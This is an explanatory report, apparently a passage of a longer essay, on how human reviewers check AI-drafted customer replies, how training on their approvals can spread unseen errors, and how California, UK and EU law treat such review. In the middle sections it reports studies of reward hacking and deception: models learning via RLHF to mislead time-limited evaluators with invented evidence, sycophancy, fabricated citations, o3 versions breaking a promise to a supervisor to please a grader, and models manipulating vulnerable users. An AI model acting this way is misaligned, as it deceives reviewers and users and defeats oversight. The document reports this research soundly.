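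A link that the reviewer doesn't open can also be wrong. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 760,000 citations in answers from ten models that search the web and found that 30.6% distorted their sources. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), the factual accuracy of cited claims ranged from 39% to 77% depending on the model, and providers whose models cited more sources tended to be less accurate. A shop with one returns policy gives its model fewer chances to cite the wrong page, but it's still better to print the relevant line of the policy beside the claim, where the reviewer can read it without clicking.

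### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Highlighting is meant to help reviewers spend their few seconds on the sentences that need checking. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested it on 12 people, who used a model's answers to take short quizzes about an invented company's documents. They could open the documents, but had five minutes for each answer and its three questions. GPT-5 highlighted the sentences it judged unsupported.

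| Display | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for "contradicts the source" and "not in the source" | 87.5% |
| Two colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

Any highlighting helped. Adding a second colour made checking take about 11% longer than using one, and its extra benefit could be chance. Explanations did not measurably improve accuracy, yet people ranked the display that included them as the most useful. With explanations, people also opened the source documents less often, about nine times per 20 answers instead of 12. A company that chose its review screen by staff preference could easily pick the wrong one.

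The main experiment can't show whether people overlook errors outside the highlights, because GPT-5 had marked all 104 sentences that contained one. In a follow-up that tested this more directly, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on ten of 20 further answers. People got 79% of the questions right on those ten, compared with 90% on the rest. They scored about 79% with no highlighting too, so bad highlights may only have cancelled the benefit of highlighting. However, the two sets had different questions, and everyone did the follow-up last.

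The eye-tracking study of breast screening gives a clearer warning, because its readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used the AI than when they worked alone. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty phrase by phrase, warns that people may likewise assume unhighlighted text has been checked. It also points out that uncertainty scores based on consistency are lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time. If the shop's model always writes "60 days", a highlighter that uses these scores would leave the worst sentence in Mr Hale's reply unmarked.

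Reviewers may check an answer faster with highlights on its supporting facts than with highlights on its uncertain parts. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students verified answers faster when the screen highlighted the facts in the question that each answer relied on. The same paper cites earlier work in which poor highlights reduced accuracy.

A confidence percentage beside the draft is harder to interpret than a highlight. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about such percentages. Some took 85% confidence to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was right, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had only small effects on how people saw the answer. Warren and colleagues also cite a study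 in which highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

### An automated check before the human one

Chen and colleagues at Stanford compared their automated checker with a physician on 100 draft messages to patients. The physician found errors in 57 drafts and the checker flagged 36. They deliberately included many drafts that software had flagged, so errors are probably less common in ordinary drafts. At the finest level, with 59 types of error, the checker found 58% of the physician's errors, and 44% of its flags were correct.

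Those figures somewhat understate the checker's accuracy, because a flag counted as wrong if it named the wrong type of error in a draft that did have one. When Chen and colleagues compared only the five broad categories, the checker found 64% of the errors, and about 60% of its flags were correct. Before judging a draft, the checker read up to five replies that clinicians had sent to similar messages. Without these replies, it found only 29% of the errors at the most detailed level of classification. Even with them, it flagged twice as many drafts as the physician did for communication problems and a third fewer for clinical reasoning, so it was weakest on errors that a reviewer also finds hard to see.

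The share of a checker's flags that are false depends on how many drafts are wrong. Suppose 5% of the shop's 600 drafts an hour contain an error, and a checker flags 58% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the good ones. It flags about 17 wrong drafts and 29 good ones. Fully checking those 46 drafts takes 1.6 reviewers, compared with 21 for checking everything, but the other 13 wrong drafts go out. If reviewers spent the same time on drafts picked at random, they would find only two or three errors. So the checker is worth having, even though most of its flags are false.

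If the model improves until only 1% of drafts are wrong, the same checker flags three or four wrong drafts and 30 good ones an hour. Nine out of ten alarms are false, so reviewers have good reason to stop taking them seriously. A less sensitive checker would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. *GhostCite* (2026) reports an extreme case of high sensitivity. Of 13 models that judged whether academic references were valid, the only one to beat guessing caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

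A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. If 5% of drafts are wrong and the checker misses 42% of errors regardless of their kind, 2.1% of drafts have an unflagged error. If the checker misses every error the drafting model makes, the figure stays at 5%. This can happen when both rely on the same outdated policy page, or when the shop uses one model for both jobs.

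A checker can also give convincing evidence when it is wrong. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a model that checked a table of facts from research documents after the researchers had planted errors in it. The model confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers for them.

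Specific instructions help a model catch more errors when it reviews text. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in scientific manuscripts and asked two models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check figures and claims. These were older models reading long papers, so current ones should do much better on a 60-word reply. The shop doesn't need a model to check a fixed rule. An ordinary program can compare the order date with the 30-day limit, and it will be wrong only if the record or the rule is wrong.

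People may also look less carefully when a model helps them. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices inspected software specifications for badly written requirements. With ChatGPT's help, they detected flaws less accurately and saved no significant time. Those who started with ChatGPT also learned less, which matters if the shop trains new reviewers on drafts that software has already checked.

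### Judging before seeing the draft

A reviewer who decides what the customer should get before reading the draft can't anchor on it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements and judged how likely a defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system also gave an assessment, which contradicted the statements in the last of three cases. In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

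The advantage was not statistically significant at the next step. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% in the other group. A second experiment with 260 people had the same outcome. The software therefore needs to save the first judgement and compare it with the draft. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the AI gives a second opinion and another person settles any disagreement.

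For the kettle, the reviewer would see the message and the order, choose "refund" or "repair", and only then see the draft. If she chose "repair", the software would hold the draft, which promised a refund. Reading the message takes about 15 seconds and each lookup about 20, all before she reads the draft, so the shop should save this method for expensive decisions.

Requiring a reason is a weaker version of the same idea, and Agudo and colleagues did not test it. If the form accepts any text, a hurried reviewer can type "fine". Requiring the order date makes the reviewer look it up, but if the software can tell whether the reviewer typed the right date, it could check the date without the reviewer. Required reasons make more sense for judgements that software can't verify, such as whether a customer deserves an exception.

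### Checklists and shorter drafts

A checklist can prompt reviewers to look for omissions. Going through all 59 of Stanford's error types at two seconds each would take about two minutes, so the list has to be short and depend on the message. For a complaint about an electrical product, a single question might be enough, such as "Does the customer mention heat, smoke or an injury?" Alharbi's result suggests that telling a checker what to compare can matter a lot, though his checkers were models. Reviewers can tick a box without looking, and a list can't cover a problem its author never thought of.

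Shorter drafts give the reviewer less to check. Mr Hale didn't ask about free delivery or how to return the drill, so deleting the two sentences on those topics would save about ten seconds of reading and 40 seconds of lookups. But a model told to be brief may also cut a warning, or leave out information that the customer may then have to write again to get.

### Planted errors

A shop that makes these changes still won't know how many errors its reviewers catch. Airports measure this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that a screener who spots the weapon learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*,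 the method also makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback, which can improve their motivation.

The shop could plant ten wrong drafts a day among the 480 that a reviewer checks at a minute each. Checking them would take ten minutes a day. If 1% of real drafts are wrong, the planted drafts would also triple the number of errors she sees, which should make her less likely to miss each one. If she catches 60 of the 100 errors planted over ten days, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

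The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many errors reach customers. If reviewers who catch 60% of planted errors correct 18 real ones in a week, there were probably about 30 real errors, of which 12 reached customers. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the shop plants only obvious errors, such as wrong names and absurd prices, its reviewers will score well and still miss the overheating battery. Reviewers may also come to recognise the tests, or resent them if managers use the scores to punish people. The software must stop every planted draft that a reviewer approves, or customers will receive false promises.

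### The reply to Mr Hale, redesigned

With these changes, the shop's draft could read: "Dear Mr Hale, I'm sorry that your drill bits are late. We will refund £20.00 to your card. Please stop charging the drill's battery. I have passed your report to our product safety team."

| Error in the first draft | Change | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| £25.00 instead of £20.00 | A program fills in the price paid and shows "£25.00 less 20%" beside it | Checks that the refund is for the right item |
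| 60 days to return the drill | The model leaves out return terms unless the customer asks, and a program fills in the last date if he does | Nothing |
| A year of free delivery | A program blocks any offer that isn't on the shop's list | Nothing |
| No mention of the battery | Software highlights his sentence about the heat and asks whether the draft deals with it | Compares the sentence with the draft |

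The new draft has 34 words and takes eight to nine seconds to read. The highlighted sentence takes another three to four, which leaves about three of the reviewer's 15 seconds for the price. She can now check the amount and the safety warning in that time, whereas before she could verify nothing. The shop has moved some of the work elsewhere, since somebody has to maintain the list of offers and the safety question.

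The reviewer still hasn't read the rest of Mr Hale's message, which would take another seven seconds. If a colleague refunded the drill bits by telephone yesterday and didn't record it, the shop pays twice. The sentence about the product safety team is false unless the software has filed the report. If Mr Hale had written only that the drill "left a mark on my hand", the software might have highlighted nothing, and she would have seen a short, polite draft with the right price and no warning about the battery.

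## What approvals and edits teach the model

When the reviewer sends Mr Hale his reply, the shop can save her decision and use it to train the next version of its model. Her decisions may then affect many more replies than she reads. The model should learn to avoid the errors she corrects if she checks carefully, but if she hurries, it may learn to write drafts with errors she doesn't notice.

### From review log to training data

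Each entry in a review log contains the customer's message, the draft and what the reviewer did with it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from such a log. The model can learn to imitate the final text, or it can learn from pairs in which the edited version counts as better than the draft. It can also be trained to minimize a penalty based on the amount of editing, which is zero if the reviewer changed nothing.

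| What the reviewer did | Usual training label |
|---|---|
| Sent the draft as written | Good example, zero cost |
| Edited the draft | Edited version better than draft |
| Discarded it and wrote a reply | Reviewer's reply better than draft |
| Discarded it and sent nothing | Bad example |

Any of these labels can be wrong, because the log doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the draft.

Preference training is the method that uses pairs. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to score replies so that the scores predict people's choices. The usual formula is

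chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that scores two points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Training then adjusts the drafting model to write replies that score higher. A newer method skips the reward model and uses the pairs directly to make the preferred replies more probable. Neither method checks whether a reply is true.

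*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) argues that edits are a promising source of preferences because editors know that their version should be better than the original. But the edited version can still contain errors. If a reviewer corrects the greeting and leaves the false limit of "60 days", both versions contain it, so comparing them doesn't train the model to avoid it. Training the model to imitate the final text would reinforce the error.

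Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the technology company T-Tech that proposes messages and other actions for support staff to accept or correct. Of 9,370 rejections, an estimated 37.2% reflected personal preference or optional steps. Preference training on this feedback brought no improvement, but adding the staff's corrections as examples to imitate raised accuracy on previously rejected cases from 15% to 26%.

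T-Tech also used the accept-or-correct decisions to train a second model that selects which actions can run without approval. An error that staff habitually accept could therefore skip review. In live use, however, the system completed 45% of sessions without staff, and blind raters found no significant change in correctness.

### Airbnb's Agent-in-the-Loop pilot

Airbnb asked its support staff for more than a click. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, report a pilot in which 40 employees labelled more than 5,000 cases while helping customers in the United States. The software showed them two suggested replies, and they recorded:

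1. which reply they preferred, and by how much
2. whether they adopted a reply, and why, in their own words
3. how relevant the model's source documents were
4. what information was missing, such as a policy they had relied on

The preference records little more than a click. The written reason and the relevance scores give more information, and when the employee names a missing policy, that is also evidence that they knew or looked up what the reply needed.

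Each step took a median of one to two minutes. That was manageable because these customers expected a reply within hours, but it would be too slow for live chat. When employees labelled cases after the conversation, the first three kinds of label were about as reliable, but agreement with the checkers on missing information fell from 76.5% to 63.9%.

| Measure | Before | After training on the pilot's labels |
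|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents that the search found | 63.4% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.713 |
| Correctness score, based on employees' review | 0.851 | 0.882 |

Employees adopted 4.5% more replies, and Airbnb could retrain its models in weeks instead of three months. Live labelling accounts for only part of the improvement in the replies, because training on labels from Airbnb's older, separate process had already raised helpfulness to 0.691 and correctness to 0.868.

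The helpfulness score estimates how likely staff are to prefer a reply, so it measures approval more than accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model only on clear preferences. Its helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score, which measures how well its sources matched those that people chose, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the pairs in which the employee had also adopted the reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137.

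### How an unseen error collects approvals

The concern about training on approvals has four steps:

1. Hurried reviewers approve drafts that look right.
2. Training makes the model write more drafts like the approved ones.
3. It therefore encourages whatever makes a draft look right, including false statements.
4. Drafts may become more convincing without becoming more correct.

Reviewers approve some wrong drafts because some errors leave nothing on the screen to notice. Training can teach the model to repeat those errors only if the company trains on its logs, although software that copies from previously solved tickets can repeat them without any training. Training on approvals may also favor drafts that look right over drafts that are right, but only to a degree, because correct drafts usually look right too and the training also removes the errors that reviewers do catch.

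Suppose the shop's refunds take ten working days and its model writes 1,000 drafts about refunds. Of these, 200 contain a promise to refund the money "within three working days". No reviewer checks the refund time, so all 200 go out as written. Another 750 drafts correctly give no date, but reviewers rewrite 75 of them because they seem vague. The last 50 have the wrong name, and reviewers fix 45.

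The false promise has received 200 positive labels and no negative ones. The shop now trains a new version to imitate the drafts that went out as written, and repeats this with each later version. If every version reproduces the approved drafts in the same proportions, the results are:

| Rounds of training | Drafts with a wrong name | Drafts with the false promise | Drafts sent as written |
|---|---|---|---|
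| 0 | 5% | 20% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 23% | 92% |
| 5 | Almost none | 31% | 93% |
| 10 | Almost none | 43% | 94% |

The first round nearly eliminates wrong names and reduces the share of drafts with either error from 25% to 23%. After that, errors and approvals rise together, so a manager who watched only the approval rate would think the model was still improving.

The drift comes from the ten-point gap in approval between drafts with the false promise and drafts with no date. If reviewers had approved both equally often, the false promise would have levelled off at 21%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar condition for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. To a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies get a higher average reward than other replies.

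### Evidence from people with a time limit

In the best-known test of this concern, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers that a model gave before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test.

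| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes on chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the version that used public votes. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier. After training, the model invented more persuasive evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

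Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small and are long out of date, and the tasks were harder than checking a refund. But the evaluators' time limit was similar to a reviewer's. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and would take roughly 16 minutes to read in full, so the evaluators, like a reviewer with no time for a lookup, had access to the evidence but couldn't read it all.

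*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested part of this result by putting 900 questions to 12 openly available models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before the models' later training to 56.7% after it. A simple scorer that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, gave the later models' answers the higher score 86% of the time. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward caused the inventions is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may instead have learned to follow requests for sources. The study used no human evaluators and didn't vary the reward, so it isn't a replication of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

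A related problem reached the public in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT "noticeably more sycophantic", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that its changes had weakened the main reward. Like reviewers' approvals and edits, these clicks recorded how a reply seemed at the time.

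### Models that side with the grader

A model could also learn what its grader rewards and act on that knowledge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader was a program that scores code.

The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the roles were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, on a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

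| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Since the leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, the late version was mostly following the grader. The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, although it was weak or uncertain in some tests.

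*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) gives one reason to take seriously the possibility that a drafting model might learn to treat reviewers differently. Williams and Carroll trained models on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with the rest. The study didn't train models on human approvals, so applying its findings to customer replies is a guess. A drafting model would need a good deal of such training and some way of knowing what its reviewers check. Still, a shop would be wise not to tell its drafting model which employee will review a draft.

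### Labels that can correct the bias

Companies can collect reviewers' reasons, wait for outcomes or audit a sample of replies rather than treat every approval as proof that a draft was good.

Detailed feedback seems to teach a model more than a simple choice between two replies. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), training on edits to passages that people had marked worked better than training on such choices. But reviewers can't mark an error they haven't seen, and the reasons they give may be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the standard accuracy measure. A routine check of the reward model could therefore miss a serious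 problem in the labels.

Outcomes can reveal errors that reviewers missed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant on feedback from a model playing the customer. The model gave feedback on one version right after the conversation, and on the other after seeing a simulated result of the purchase. The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people.

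| Feedback used in training | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating afterwards | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 out of 5 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that asked for feedback only at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. But the purchases were invented, and real outcomes take longer to appear. A count of repeat contacts within 48 hours, like Alibaba's three-day count, would miss the false refund promise.

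Audited labels have had the most realistic test, in T-Tech's customer support for its referral programme. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports that about a quarter of the factual claims in employees' past replies were not fully supported by the material available to the model. Many of these claims may have been true, because employees could open customer records that the model couldn't. A model trained to imitate the replies would learn to state such facts without evidence.

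T-Tech therefore had software check each claim and rewarded its model for statements supported by the sources it had retrieved. An alternative version also earned rewards for matching employees' reply templates. It won 74% of the decided comparisons on template matching but did worse with real customers. Expert reviewers found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% for the version T-Tech chose.

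In a second live trial, 28.9% of customers who dealt with the chosen model made contact again within 48 hours, compared with 34.1% of those who dealt with the company's older scripted bot. T-Tech used repeat contacts only to measure the result, so the trial doesn't show how well they would work as a training signal.

Before the next round of training, it would be better for the shop to search the log for "within three working days" and relabel all 200 drafts that contain it than to audit a small sample. Fully checking a random 100 of the 1,000 refund drafts would take about three and a half hours and find around 20 false promises to label as errors. The other 180 would still count as approved, so the promise's approval rate would fall to 90%, about the same as for drafts with no date. Training would then stop making the promise more common but would not remove it.

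## When a human review counts in law

A reviewer's approval can affect a customer's legal rights as well as the model's training. In California, it can remove a warning that a patient would otherwise receive. In the UK and the European Union, it can determine whether a person has the right to make a company reconsider a refusal. None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review.

### California's "read and reviewed"

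The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a clinic, health facility or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer saying that AI generated it, and must clearly explain how to contact a person. The disclaimer must appear at the top of an email, throughout a chat, and at the start and end of a telephone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*.

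Neither requirement applies if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider", so a licensed nurse can do the review but an unlicensed receptionist can't. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, as the Medical Board of California (2024) noted in an analysis supporting the bill. The board described the exemption as covering written messages, but the enacted text covers any communication. This difference matters little for phone calls, because nobody can review a reply in the second that a caller will wait.

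The law doesn't define "read" or "reviewed". It also doesn't explicitly require the review to happen before the message is sent, although JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* interprets it that way. That must be right in practice, because a later review can't add a disclaimer to an email the patient has already read.

Suppose a clinic's model drafts a 60-word message telling a patient that her potassium level is normal and that she should keep taking the same tablets. In five seconds, a nurse can read only about 20 words, so she hasn't read the message in any ordinary sense and the exemption shouldn't apply. After 15 seconds she has read all of it, and the clinic could plausibly argue that she has also reviewed it, because she considered whether it made sense. But she still hasn't opened the laboratory result. If "reviewed"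 means more than "read", it arguably includes checking that result, but the exemption's wording doesn't settle this.

It would also be hard to prove that a review was too short. AB 3030 doesn't require clinics to keep a record of reviews, so an inspector might find only an approval under the nurse's name. A timestamped log would be more useful because it could show that the nurse had too little time to read the message.

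Hurried review can therefore leave the patient worse off than no review. If nobody reads the draft, she learns that AI wrote it and how to reach a person, and she might look up her own result or call the clinic. If the nurse only glances at it and the clinic claims the exemption, the patient gets neither the AI notice nor the instructions, even though the draft is about as likely to be wrong as an unreviewed one.

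One argument for exempting reviewed messages from the banner is that review makes a licensed person accountable. A nurse who approves dangerous advice risks a complaint to her licensing board, much as if she had written it herself, so she has a reason to read carefully. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to pay for review. Without the exemption, a clinic could put the same banner on every message and save the nurse's time.

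The point about incentives is a good argument for some exemption. But accountability is a weaker substitute for the warning, because it comes after the harm and only if somebody traces it to the message. AB 3030 doesn't directly regulate what the messages contain, as a post on LexBlog points out, so a clinic that properly reviews a message and still sends a false one hasn't violated it. AB 3030 allows a clinic to avoid the problem by telling patients that AI drafted the message and a nurse reviewed it, and by leaving the contact instructions in.

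### Meaningful involvement in the UK

UK law on automated decision-making applies to decisions about people, not to the messages that announce them. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, the organisation must give them information about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human reconsider it if they ask. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

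In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, proposed criteria for "meaningful" human review. They appear in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), which includes *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). To see how the criteria work, suppose an insurer's software assesses a customer's claims history and photographs of a burst pipe, and refuses a £4,000 claim. A language model writes the refusal letter, and a reviewer reads it for 15 seconds, softens one sentence and sends it.

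| Criterion | What the draft guidance expects | The insurer's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Review before the decision applies to the person, while it can still change | Meets it |
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Fails if she can change only the wording |
| Competence | Training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Depends on her training |
| Attention to the data | Taking into account the data and factors behind the decision | Fails, because she never opened the photographs |

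The reviewer edited the letter and clicked Send, but by these criteria the refusal is still solely automated, because the legal test concerns involvement in the decision. If she had opened the photographs and agreed with the software, her involvement could have been meaningful even though the outcome was the same.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply the criteria to every decision, not just a sample, and advises organisations to record how the person was involved. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO had already warned in 2019 that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show they had genuinely assessed its output.

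Companies may overestimate how much their reviewers contribute to decisions. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its finding that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", and many didn't realise it. Recruitment differs from customer service, but a manager could make the same mistake about refusals drafted by a language model.

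The statutory test already applies, but the guidance isn't final, so the criteria could change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code of practice is due to follow (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The new body's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November.

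### Why a refused claim differs from a late parcel

Most support replies fall outside the UK rules because they don't contain a significant decision about anybody. A message explaining when a parcel will arrive contains no decision at all. The kettle customer's refund involves a decision, but £39 is unlikely to affect her life much. The ICO also excludes systems that only apply a simple rule written by a person, such as a list of payment cards that a shop accepts. A program that refuses every refund after 30 days would probably be excluded too.

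A refused insurance claim may well be significant. The draft guidance lists the "denial of insurance or benefits" among the financial effects to consider, along with access to a bank account. The same decision can be trivial for one customer and serious for another, so an organisation that can't reliably tell these customers apart should apply the safeguards to all of them.

The insurer may have acted lawfully in letting software refuse the claim, but it owes the customer the four safeguards even if a reviewer edited the letter. If the customer asks for a human to reconsider, the insurer must act within a month, or up to three in complex cases, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The person reconsidering the claim should have all the data the software used.

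Nominal review is riskier for a health insurer because health data belongs to a special category. An organisation can base a significant, solely automated decision on such data only under stricter conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. An insurer that wrongly believed its reviewers were meaningfully involved might not have met any of those conditions, and its refusals would then be unlawful.

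Customers whose claims get a meaningful review don't receive these four safeguards, so companies have an incentive to overstate how meaningful their reviews are. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that public bodies' duty to inform themselves adequately before deciding fills part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the education secretary ordered a council to replace its grammar schools but hadn't established whether the council could select pupils if teachers refused to help. Lord Diplock found that the minister hadn't adequately informed himself. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should likewise check how reliable the system is, as well as the facts of the case.

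This is a proposal to apply an old duty. The standard isn't strict, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The duty applies to public authorities, so it would help somebody refused a housing benefit but not the insurer's customer.

### The EU rules

Three EU provisions deal with human review, but few private messages to customers fall under any of them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions, while the AI Act regulates AI systems and some of the content they produce.

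| Provision | Applies from | Role of the human | Covers private customer messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Without human involvement, a significant decision is generally prohibited | Only if the message reports such a decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products | People must be able to oversee the system and override it | Only if the system is high-risk |
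| AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Human review can remove the duty to label a published text | No |

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for breaching the article, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's software had suspended or permanently deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, which cost them their income from the platform. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair as saying the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Uber has appealed. The case concerned lost work rather than wrong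 information in a message.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to describing the reviewer's difficulties. It requires high-risk systems to let their overseers understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop the output. Deciding who receives public benefits is a high-risk use, but an ordinary tool for drafting shop emails isn't. The EU postponed these obligations in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

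The exemption in Article 50(4) resembles California's. It lets a publisher leave the AI label off a text about matters of public interest if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A news article can qualify. Mr Hale's reply isn't published for the public, so this provision doesn't require a label whether or not a person reviews it.

Article 50 also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and the postponement doesn't cover that duty, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. When an employee approves every reply, it is less clear whether the customer is dealing directly with AI. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text in a form that machines can read. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis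 Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Human approval doesn't remove the mark, but a customer reading an email wouldn't normally see it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, which wasn't a language model, compared the treatment on each claim with a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepted for that treatment. When the two didn't match, according to the report, doctors signed off the refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

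At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take doctors 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at a minute each. An average reader reads about five words in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor working at that pace could hardly have assessed whether a patient needed the treatment.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software matches codes to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and doesn't use AI. It also said the check happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Patients sued in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the suit proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

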